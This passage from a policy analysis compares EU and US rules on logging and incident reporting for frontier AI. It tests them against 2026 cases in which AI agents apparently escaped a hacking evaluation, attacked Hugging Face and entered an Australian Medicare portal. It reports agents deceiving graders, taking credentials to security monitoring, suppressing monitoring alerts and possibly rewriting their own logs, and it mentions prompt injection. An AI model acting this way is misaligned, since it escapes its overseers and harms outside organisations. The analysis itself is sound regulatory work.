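- identifying situations in which it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or undergo a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for when it first assessed compliance and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose;
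- helping the provider monitor the system after sale;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation.

If grid-control software opens the wrong circuit breaker, that event is plainly relevant to identifying a risk, but Article 12 does not specify whether the log must also contain the sensor readings the model received or the text it produced. The provider must decide what else to record, aiming for a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose.

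The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification. These systems must record at least when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

Article 12 governs system design and does not expressly oblige anyone to leave logging switched on. A provider can make logging permanent or require it in the instructions for use, which deployers must follow. Where relevant, those instructions must explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

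### Who keeps the log, and for how long

Article 19 of the *EU AI Act* (2024) requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate automatically, "to the extent such logs are under their control". Providers must keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) imposes the same duty on deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the records they already hold under financial services law.

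The six-month retention period for logs is short compared with the ten years that a provider must keep its technical documentation. A regulator investigating an old system may therefore have documentation of how it was supposed to work but no record of what it did the previous year.

An authority that makes a reasoned request can see any logs the provider controls. The Act has no matching clause for deployers, who must cooperate with the authorities but may be unable to produce the logs. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says mid-sized companies usually have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover their AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the records.

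The Act does not define "under their control". VDE, a German engineering association, paraphrases the deployer's duty as covering logs the user can access. That works when the deployer can download the log, but less well when the deployer can view recent events on the vendor's website but cannot stop the vendor from deleting them. A better test would be whether a company can ensure that a record is kept, either by holding it or by having a right to a copy. Two companies can control the same log under this test, and both must then keep it.

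The grid-control example, with its distributor, software vendor and model developer, illustrates the possibilities:

| Record | Who holds it | Who must keep it for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Software log, when the vendor hosts the software | Vendor | Vendor, and the distributor if it can export a copy |
| Software log, when the distributor runs the software on its own servers | Distributor | Distributor |
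| The same log, when the software also sends a copy to the vendor | Both | Both |
| Prompts and outputs on the model developer's servers | Developer | The developer has no duty under these articles |

The last row matters most for frontier models. The developer supplies a component and is neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system, so it may delete its records immediately. The vendor can record the same prompts and outputs as they pass through its software, or negotiate access to the developer's records in the written agreement the Act requires between them.

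A customer can also become the provider. A company that sets up a general chat assistant to rank job applicants has changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one. Under Article 25, the company must then ensure that the system meets Article 12. The original supplier must help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. A supplier can therefore avoid the duty to help by adding a sentence to its terms, which leaves the customer to build the logging alone.

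### What the EU rules leave out

Like the stop-function requirement, the logging duties depend on how a system is used, so they usually do not cover a general coding agent, however capable its model. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models fills only part of the gap. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to monitor their models after release. The chapter lists privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs as one suitable method, but a company can choose others, such as collecting user feedback or paying outsiders to find faults. Signatories also commit to keeping their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. This preserves what a company gathers once it knows about an incident, but not usage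 records from the preceding weeks that it has already deleted.

### Standards that would fill in Article 12

Because Article 12 is so general, providers will depend on technical standards to determine what to log. Two are in preparation and are meant to be used together.

The first is the draft prEN 18229-1, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) at the Commission's request. It follows the structure of Article 12, with separate parts on events that suggest a risk, events that suggest a substantial modification, and events that providers and deployers need for monitoring. It also covers retention, privacy, log protection and continual reassessment of which events to record. According to VDE, it distinguishes changes inside a system, such as those in sensor values or performance, from changes outside it, such as new users.

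The second is an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which the European draft cites as a necessary reference. It describes common logging capabilities and an information model, which would help make different companies' logs compatible. National bodies voted on the first full draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment, so neither was finished.

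Timing is a concern even after the EU's postponement. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) page gives 14 June 2027 as the planned date for the European edition of the international standard. That would leave providers less than six months before the first high-risk duties begin in December 2027, and standards work often runs late. Both this standard and prEN 18229-1 will be voluntary. Once the Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow the standard are legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. VDE expects prEN 18229-1 to provide this presumption.

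### What American bills would have companies record

The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers to take "reasonable care", before using or releasing a covered model, to ensure as far as reasonably possible that people could accurately and reliably attribute the model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, to that model.

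A developer could hardly have traced an agent's actions to a model without some kind of log, but the bill did not require one or set a retention period. A developer might have argued that identifying marks in the model's outputs or network traffic were enough. The clause also covered tracing an action to a model, which may have millions of users, so evidence that a particular model broke into a company's systems would not identify the customer who directed it to do so.

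Unlike the shutdown duty, the attribution duty did not apply to use only for training or reasonable evaluation of the model, so it would not have covered a test like the one in July. The bill was stricter about safety tests. It required a developer to record the tests and results behind its pre-release assessment in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the records until five years after it withdrew the model.

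The bill would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to record the identity, contact details, business purpose and means of payment of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model. They would also have had to keep the IP addresses from which the customer used or administered the machines, with the date and time of each access. The companies would have had to keep "appropriate records" of their actions under these rules for seven years and show them to the Attorney General on request, although the bill did not clearly apply the seven-year period to the IP addresses. To limit the personal data involved, they could have asked corporate customers for company contact details instead of an employee's.

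These records would have helped the state find out who had rented a cluster and when, but they would have contained nothing about what a model did there.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, companies would have to preserve weights and telemetry only once an emergency order is issued. The bill does not set a preservation period or define telemetry, so a company that had stored only hourly request totals could comply by preserving those. Companies would also have to be able to suspend a dangerous "use pattern". Recognising one implies some live monitoring, but a monitor can scan traffic without storing any of it.

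A developer may also delete records before the government issues an order. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, an order issued on 20 July, when it found the link to Hugging Face, would have come too late to save anything from before 20 June, including the agents' first known exchanges of messages in late May. A six-month retention period would have preserved those exchanges.

No American law in force appears to require frontier model developers to keep usage logs. Developers need some records to notice incidents and describe them under state reporting laws, but those laws let them choose which records to keep. Some customers must keep logs under rules for their industry. Federal health-privacy rules, for example, require hospitals to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, which would include an AI agent's activity there.

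### Reconstructing six hours of an agent's work

Suppose the distributor's night engineer starts an agent at 22:00 to prepare the grid for maintenance, and the agent runs until 04:00. It can read sensor data and maintenance notes, message repair crews and send commands to circuit breakers. At 01:40 it opens the wrong breaker and cuts power to a clinic. The engineer reverses the command twelve minutes later.

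If the agent acts once every ten seconds, it takes 2,160 actions in six hours. If each action adds four kilobytes of text, the full record is less than nine megabytes, so storage cost is no reason to leave anything out.

The last column of the table shows what Article 12 clearly requires the system to be able to record. "No" means the text does not settle whether an item is required, and a provider could reasonably argue that it is not.

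| What investigators need | What it would tell them | Clearly required by Article 12? |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier, start and end times | Which actions belong to this run | No; the article requires times of use only for remote biometric identification |
| Account and person that started the run | Who gave the agent its task | No |
| Versions and settings of the model and software | Whether an update came before the fault | Only for changes that may be a substantial modification |
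| Instructions and data the model received | What it read before 01:40 | No |
| The model's outputs, including written reasoning | How it arrived at the command | No |
| Each tool call, with time, target and credentials | The command that opened the breaker | Yes, if the action may create a risk |
| The result of each call | That the breaker opened and the clinic lost power | Yes, if the result may indicate a risk |
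| Programs and other agents it started | Whether anything kept running after 04:00 | No |
| Errors, blocked actions and alarms | Whether there were earlier warnings | Yes, if they may indicate a risk |
| Human approvals, overrides and stops | Who approved the plan and who reversed it | No; the article requires reviewers' identities only for remote biometric identification |

Investigators with a log of only the clearly required items could establish that the agent opened the breaker at 01:40 and that an alarm followed, but not why the agent acted. It might have received a faulty sensor reading, misread a correct one, or followed an instruction that somebody planted in a maintenance note, a form of attack called prompt injection. Each cause has a different remedy, and investigators need the model's input and output text to tell them apart. Even the model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence,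 because it does not always match what produced the action.

The provider might have to record more than the table shows. The provider would find it hard to fulfil its own monitoring duty without knowing what caused faults, so a court could read Article 12 as requiring the additional records. The European standard may settle some of these points.

The evidence would also be in several places. The vendor's software would hold the tool calls, the distributor's equipment would have its own record of the breaker, and the developer's servers might hold the prompts. Investigators can combine these only if the companies' clocks are synchronized and each record carries the same run identifier, which is one reason an international information model would help.

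Preserving the weights, as the federal bill would require after an order, would let investigators rerun the model to see whether it repeats the error. They would need the exact inputs and settings from the log, and they would have to run the model many times because it can respond differently to the same input.

The log must also be kept where the agent cannot alter it. An agent with as much access as those in July could delete or rewrite its own record unless the company immediately sent each entry to a separate store where entries can be added but not changed or deleted. Article 12 does not mention tampering, although the Act's general cybersecurity rules and the draft standard's part on protecting logs are relevant.

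### The conflict with privacy

The most useful parts of a log are often the most private. In the grid example, they are mainly sensor data and an engineer's notes. In a chat service, they could include a user's medical worries, legal problems or unpublished work.

EU data-protection law allows companies to collect only the personal data they need for a purpose, and to keep it no longer than necessary. These limits also apply to logs under the AI Act, which must be kept for at least six months unless data-protection law provides otherwise. Data-protection law allows companies to process data to meet a legal obligation, which reduces the conflict between the two laws. The most sensible reading is that a provider should keep the required log for six months but leave out personal details that serve none of Article 12's purposes. A provider that wanted to keep every conversation for years would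 need a separate justification.

Zero data retention contracts, under which the developer stores neither prompts nor outputs, pose a more direct problem because the developer cannot later reconstruct what an agent did under the customer's account. Law firms, banks and hospitals want these terms because a developer cannot leak, misuse or hand over text it does not have. The developer normally still has billing records, and automated filters may be able to check traffic as it passes.

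A zero-data-retention contract limits only what the developer keeps. The customer can still keep a full log, and if it deploys a high-risk system, it must keep the logs that are under its control regardless of the contract. Zero data retention is therefore compatible with the EU rules as long as the vendor or deployer records what it needs before the developer deletes its copy.

A copyright case showed that a court can override a company's promise to delete data. The New York Times had sued OpenAI over the use of its articles and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT produced for users. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those whose deletion users had requested or privacy laws might require. OpenAI objected that this broke its commitments to users, but the district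 judge upheld the order in June.

The order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API customers. It did not affect customers with zero data retention, since OpenAI stored none of their text. The duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, though OpenAI had to keep the data it had already saved. That November, Wang separately ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

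The case did not concern safety, but it shows how logs kept for safety could be used for other purposes. Once a company holds a log, courts can order it to keep the log longer than planned and to show it to people whom users never had in mind. A law requiring logs for emergencies would create the same exposure unless it also restricted their other uses. The case also gives customers with sensitive data a strong reason to insist on zero data retention, which leaves developers with fewer records of some of the most important uses of their models.

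### Keeping less, or making it harder to read

One option is to keep only metadata, such as the time, account, model version and name of each tool, without the text. This would often be enough to trace an attack to an account and suspend that account. In the grid example, it would show that the agent read a note at 01:38 and sent a command at 01:40, but not whether the note contained a planted instruction. Metadata can also be revealing. A record that somebody used a debt-advice tool every night for a month is personal data even if it contains none of their words.

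Deleting the full text after a short period reduces how much a thief could steal or a court could demand. The drawback, as the dates of the July breach show, is that an incident may be discovered after the text has been deleted. A company can reduce this risk by automatically saving the full record whenever a monitor raises an alert and letting the rest expire. This would not preserve runs in which the model avoided detection, where investigators would most need the text.

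A third possibility is for the company to keep the full log but encrypt it, splitting the key with an independent body so that neither could read the text alone. They would record each time they opened it. This would protect users against curious employees and many thieves, but a judge could still order both keyholders to open the log. In an emergency, access could also be delayed by hours unless the independent body has someone on duty at night. Live monitoring would have to happen before encryption, so users would still have to trust the company with the text briefly.

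The right balance between logging and privacy depends on what the model can do. An agent that can change outside systems justifies a full record kept for at least six months, and sealed if it contains personal data. For an ordinary chat, it is easier to defend keeping metadata and, for a short period, the full text. Internal tests of unreleased models raise the fewest privacy concerns because they usually involve no customers, so a law could require complete logs of them.

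Customers who insist on zero data retention could keep the full log themselves and agree to produce it after an incident. This would work for a bank whose agent malfunctioned, but not for a customer who used the agent to attack someone, because that customer would have a strong reason to destroy the log.

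## Incident-reporting rules, tested against the breaches of 2026

California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report certain incidents since 1 January 2026. But it did not clearly require OpenAI to report the July attack on Hugging Face, and it almost certainly did not require the company to report its models' intrusion into an Australian government health portal, which it learned of in August. The main obstacle in both cases was the law's definition of a reportable incident. The deadline was also a minor problem in the first case and a bigger one in the second.

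### The rules compared

| Rule and status | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | An incident that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm | 72 hours | California Attorney General | None required | 10% of the model's training compute cost, 30% for later violations; only after harm or an imminent threat |
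| SB 53 (in force) | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority | Reports confidential; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from 1 January 2027) | A critical safety incident, defined much as in SB 53 | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by the office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
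| EU AI Act, Article 73 (not yet applicable in practice) | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Authority of the member state where it happened | None required | Set by member states |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (in force; Code optional) | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None required | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
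| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A covered incident | 15 days | Secretary of Homeland Security | Exempt from public-records laws | $2 million a day |

Illinois has also enacted SB 315, which Jefferson Public Radio describes as similar to California's SB 53. If SB 315 defines an incident in much the same way as SB 53, it will lead to the same results in the two cases below, whatever its reporting deadline.

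The Code of Practice has the most finely graded deadlines. A company that signs its safety chapter must send a first report within two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights), ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of that.

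A deadline also depends on when the clock starts. SB 53 counts from the day the developer discovers a critical safety incident, and the federal bill from the day the company "becomes aware" of a covered incident. A company could therefore argue that it had seen odd behaviour for weeks without discovering an incident. SB 1047 addressed this argument by starting its 72 hours when the developer learned of the incident or of facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred, whichever came first.

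The U.S. House of Representatives bill weakens its fifteen-day deadline by allowing 30 days to correct technical defects and minor ("de minimis") violations. A company that missed the deadline could file a few weeks late and argue that the delay was minor. The Secretary might disagree, but the bill does not define "de minimis."

None of these rules requires a developer whose model has broken into a system to tell the system's owner. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that held the exposed data to report the breach, but it cannot do so until it knows about the breach. When the intruder is an AI agent, its developer may be the only party that knows.

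### What counts as a critical safety incident in California

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any one of four things:

1. unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm resulting from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

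The clause on weights is surprisingly narrow. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this clause until somebody was hurt. By then the thief might have been running the model for months. SB 1047 would have required a report of the theft itself if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

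A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. An autonomous cyberattack is therefore the right kind of event for the second clause, but that clause requires harm from a risk that has materialised, which most naturally means harm on that scale. One could argue that a smaller harm of the same kind is enough, though the word "catastrophic" would then have little meaning.

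The loss-of-control clause has no such threshold, so one injured person is enough to trigger it. But it doesn't cover harm to property or data, so an agent could take over a bank's systems, copy every customer's records and cost the bank $900 million without triggering it.

The deception clause is the only part of the law that can require a report before anybody suffers harm. Jefferson Public Radio leaves it out, describing the law as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have already happened. The clause has three conditions, and a developer could dispute whether each is met. First, the model must have used deception. A model that exploits a software flaw to get past a firewall has defeated a control, but it has not obviously deceived anyone. Second, the behaviour must have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit" it. This exclusion is much narrower than the federal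 bill's, which covers all structured testing, because a test of hacking skills is not a test of whether the model deceives its developer. Third, the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

The definition also limits the 24-hour rule, which applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Suppose an agent seizes control of a hospital's ventilators but has not yet harmed a patient. The danger is imminent, but unless the agent also deceived its developer, the developer could say that no critical safety incident had occurred and that the 24 hours would not start until the first injury.

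SB 53 gives the state other sources of information. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident through the same channel as developers, so Hugging Face could have filed a report about its attacker. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could reveal that a company considers its test environments weak, but the law does not require them to list individual incidents.

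### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack of 11–13 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found the link, and made its role public on 21 July.

The two sides in California's later lawsuit describe the discovery differently. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In OpenAI's chronology, an internal alert on 19 July prompted the response that uncovered the link. The accounts may be compatible, since Hugging Face's public announcement came first, but a regulator would need to decide which event started the reporting period.

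Two reporting duties were in force at the time. The first, SB 53, could have applied only through its deception clause, because nobody reported a death or injury and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. The evidence on deception is mixed. The agents tried to deceive automated graders but apparently made little effort to thwart human reviewers. They also obtained credentials for part of OpenAI's security monitoring, which the state could call deception by stealth and OpenAI could call ordinary hacking. The evaluation exclusion would probably not have protected OpenAI, because the test was designed to elicit hacking only within set limits. It is less clear whether the attack demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, though hundreds of agents jointly attacking an outside company looks like good evidence that it did. A cautious lawyer would have advised OpenAI to report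 by 4 August, fifteen days after it found the link, but there was also a respectable case for not reporting.

The second was Article 55. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which lists cyberattacks among the incidents to be reported within five days. If OpenAI was selling GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU by then, a report to the AI Office was probably due by 25 July. It is less clear whether the requirement covered the unreleased model, which did most of the damage, because the Act largely exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for a missed report, because its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August.

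Both reports would have been confidential. Outsiders therefore have no register in which to check whether OpenAI filed either of them.

If the clock starts on 20 July, OpenAI's public announcement came sooner than any deadline in the table, so a shorter deadline would have changed nothing. The length of the deadline matters a great deal once the definition of a reportable incident includes the warning signs. OpenAI had known about forbidden internet access since late May, and on 27 June its responders traced suspicious activity to the hacking evaluation. If a rule had covered that earlier loss of control and had started the clock on a reasonable belief, a 72-hour report would have been due on 30 June, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A 15-day report would have been due on 12 July, when the agents were already inside.

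If the company had reported early, an official could have asked why the evaluation was still running, and the company's leaders, who did not have all the facts, would have had to read the report before it was sent. This would not have guaranteed a better outcome, since the state had no power to stop the evaluation.

A later OpenAI disclosure fits SB 53's deception clause better than the breach does. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company reported in early October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Internal deployment is not an evaluation, and suppressing alerts subverts monitoring. If an agent did this deceptively, the only remaining question under the statute would be whether the behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic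 risk.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the California complaint cites access to non-public data on Australian government websites that month. OpenAI knew about the intrusion in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September. News coverage followed on 23 September.

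The government therefore heard about the intrusion at least ten weeks after it happened. OpenAI took ten to forty days to pass on what it knew, depending on when in August it found out. During that time the portal's operators had no particular reason to search their records for an intruder, close the route it had used or warn patients.

SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report. Nobody is known to have suffered bodily injury, and a leak of health data does not count as one. The model had entered someone else's system, but the deception clause could apply only if it had also deceived its own developer by hiding its actions from OpenAI's monitors in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

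Even a report under SB 53 would not have gone directly to Australia. California may pass incident reports to its Legislature and Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the statute does not mention foreign governments. Australia would have depended on Washington to forward the warning. Only the 24-hour rule requires reporting to whichever authority is appropriate for the incident, and it did not apply because nobody's life was at risk.

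Article 73 would not have applied, for a similar reason. It requires a report to the authority of the member state where the incident occurred, and Australia is not a member state. It also covers only high-risk systems, and an agent exploring the internet is not one. Article 55 has no comparable territorial wording. If a model on the EU market was responsible, the Code's category for cyberattacks could have required a report to the AI Office within five days, by 5 September at the latest. The AI Office might then have learned of the incident before the Australian government did, but it would have had no obligation to inform that government.

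The next table shows how each rule would have applied if it had been in force and had covered the company. Time runs from 20 July for Hugging Face and from an unknown day in August for Medicare.

| Rule | Hugging Face breach | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Probably reportable, by 23 July | Arguable; due by 3 September at the latest |
| SB 53 | Arguable under the deception clause, by 4 August | Almost certainly not reportable |
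| RAISE Act | Arguable for the same reason, by 23 July | Almost certainly not reportable |
| Article 73 | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Article 55 and Code | Probably reportable for GPT-5.6 Sol, by 25 July | Possible if the model was on the EU market; due by 5 September at the latest |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Uncertain because of the testing exclusion, by 4 August | Uncertain for the same reason if it happened during testing; due within 15 days |

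SB 1047 covers the breaches best because it defined reportable incidents by risk. It would have required a report if a model's autonomous behaviour, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, demonstrably increased the chance of a critical harm. The July attack fits both descriptions. A single intrusion into a health portal is a weaker case, because OpenAI could have argued that it did not increase the chance of mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

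The Medicare case is also the one in which the deadline matters. OpenAI would have met a 15-day limit if it learned of the intrusion on or after 26 August. It would have missed a limit of 48 hours, 72 hours or five days if it learned of the intrusion on any date in August. This calculation makes the 15-day rules look stronger than they are, because the report went to the victim's government and none of those rules would have required OpenAI to contact Australia.

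### What California has published, and what it has sued over

By early December 2026, the Office of Emergency Services had apparently not published any incident report or summary, and SB 53 did not yet require it to. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, omitting anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the office may struggle to give specifics without identifying one of them.

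Most of what the public knows has come from the companies, outside researchers and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Other states also had to ask OpenAI for information. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a joint demand by several attorneys general, although it wrongly describes the experimental model as released.

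Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint states that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than either the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI counted these cases itself, that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that some may have been trivial. Even so, the number shows how little SB 53's definition captures. California had required incident reports for more than ten months, yet its attorney general was complaining in court that he could not find out what the incidents were.

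The suit's two claims are that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance. It makes no separate claim under SB 53. A missed SB 53 report could in principle support the first claim, because a claim of unlawful practices can rest on a breach of another statute. But neither the complaint's introduction nor the accounts by NPR, the Associated Press and IBTimes UK mention a missed report. The allegations about disclosure concern OpenAI's response to the investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of refusing to describe "the full universe of incidents" and of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

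Bonta may have had good reasons to avoid SB 53. He would have had to prove that the events were critical safety incidents, which the law defines mostly by death or injury, and the argument over deception could have gone either way. The Unfair Competition Law lets him attack OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards without proving such an incident. But the complaint seeks only $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so it would take 400 such penalties to match SB 53's maximum for one unreported incident. The state also seeks OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct and a court order changing its practices, which could cost the company far more.

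OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to its published reports and said it would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

A group of non-profits had brought a separate case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX a few days earlier. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on that law. Its examples include an attempt to hack a university's digital library, a false murder tip that an AI model submitted to the Philadelphia police, and access to Georgia's vote-count data without paying for it. On the facts described, none would clearly be a critical safety incident under SB 53, though the false tip could seriously harm the person it names.

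### Repairing SB 53

Governor Newsom's September order asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". According to CalMatters, the November recommendations would set a 48-hour deadline for critical safety incidents and widen the range of reportable events. The existing 24-hour rule for imminent danger would presumably remain. Governor-elect Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law.

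Of these changes, the wider definition matters most. With the present definition, a 48-hour deadline would not have led to a report about Medicare, and OpenAI could still have argued that the Hugging Face breach did not meet that definition. With both changes, the first Hugging Face report would have been due by 22 July and the Medicare report by 2 September at the latest.

"Loss of control" is too vague to use without a definition, because models constantly do things their developers did not intend in everyday testing. The Legislature could name events that a company can recognise without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. Three would cover most of the cases above: a model gains access to a system without its owner's agreement, obtains unauthorised administrator access within the developer's own infrastructure, or disables or evades monitoring. The definition should include these events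 when they happen in tests, unless the test was designed to produce them and they stayed within it. Theft of model weights should count as a reportable incident even if nobody is injured.

The 24-hour rule should apply whenever a frontier model poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, whether or not the event already qualifies as a critical safety incident. A developer could then warn a hospital's emergency services without first deciding whether the event meets the statutory definition.

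The deadline should also run from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, as SB 1047's did. Otherwise a company gains time by investigating slowly, and the staff who best understand an alert have a reason not to write down what they think it means.

The recommendations also propose extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. That would give the state another way to learn of incidents that a company decides are not reportable. The proposal is relevant to the OpenAI case because, according to NPR, the state accuses the company of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns.

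### Too many reports, or too late

The usual objection to a broad definition, that officials would receive more reports than they could review, has some force. The non-profits' complaint cites reports that companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. Three thousand reports a year would be about twelve every working day, and a small state office could easily miss an important one. The federal bill's clause on concealment, which sets no minimum level of harm, would add to the number.

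Sorting incidents by where their effects occurred would reduce the reporting load. Developers could include an agent's failed attempt to run a forbidden command inside a sealed test in a quarterly count. They would have to file a report within 48 hours if an agent reached an outside system or disabled their monitoring. California would have learned of the pattern behind OpenAI's 80 cases from the quarterly counts months before the lawsuit, with little extra work for the company, which had evidently counted them anyway.

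Short deadlines produce incomplete reports. On 23 July, for example, OpenAI's staff wrongly believed that all work with the model family had stopped. But SB 53 initially requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, and the developer can file an amended report later. A company can manage this in two days if regulators treat honest mistakes in a first report as normal.

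Legal exposure is the more serious worry, and the California suit has made it worse. The state relies heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its August chronology and its October report on agents that could disable monitoring. The admission about 80 losses of control appears on the complaint's third page. SB 53 keeps reports from the public but doesn't stop the Attorney General from using them. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that the safest report is a short one filed as late as possible.

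Complete immunity would let a company escape the consequences of its own negligence by reporting it. A narrower protection seems better. The state could not use a prompt and truthful report as evidence when seeking a penalty, but it could prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. The federal bill takes a small step in this direction by requiring the Secretary to consider voluntary disclosure of the violation when setting a fine. The penalty for concealment also has to be large enough to deter it. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue may decide that a $1 million fine for an unreported incident is cheaper than the lawsuit that a report could lead to.

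Staying silent about incidents also creates legal risk. Much of the state's case against OpenAI is about signs it missed and information it withheld. If OpenAI had sent regulators a frank list of incidents in August, Bonta could not have made some of his most damaging allegations, though he would probably still have had reason to investigate.

Companies also have a legitimate security reason to delay publication. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press, and an early public description could have helped others exploit it before anyone fixed it. This risk supports keeping reports confidential in the first days, but it does not justify withholding them from the affected organisation, whose staff usually have to fix the vulnerability.

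The victim should therefore get the fastest notice. A developer that finds another organisation's credentials or data among its agents' files normally knows enough to send a warning within hours, even if it doesn't yet know which model was responsible or whether a statute applies. Hugging Face received such a warning on the day OpenAI made the connection. Australia waited at least ten days, and no rule in force or proposed would have set a deadline for notifying it.

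## Whether the duties reach models that other parties run

Cloud companies resell access to developers' models, some customers run a model on a closed network, and anyone can download a model whose weights the developer has published. SB 1047, the AI Kill Switch Act and the EU AI Act use different tests to decide who must comply, so the same copy of a model can fall under one but not the other two.

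### The tests for who must comply

The final text of SB 1047, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), limited a full shutdown to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". Legislators added that condition during 2024 but never defined control. If control meant the technical ability to stop a copy, the duty was partly circular, because a developer that had built no way to stop a licensed copy did not control it and so did not need one. If control also included a contractual right to have the copy stopped, the developer could still have avoided the duty by leaving that right out of the contract.

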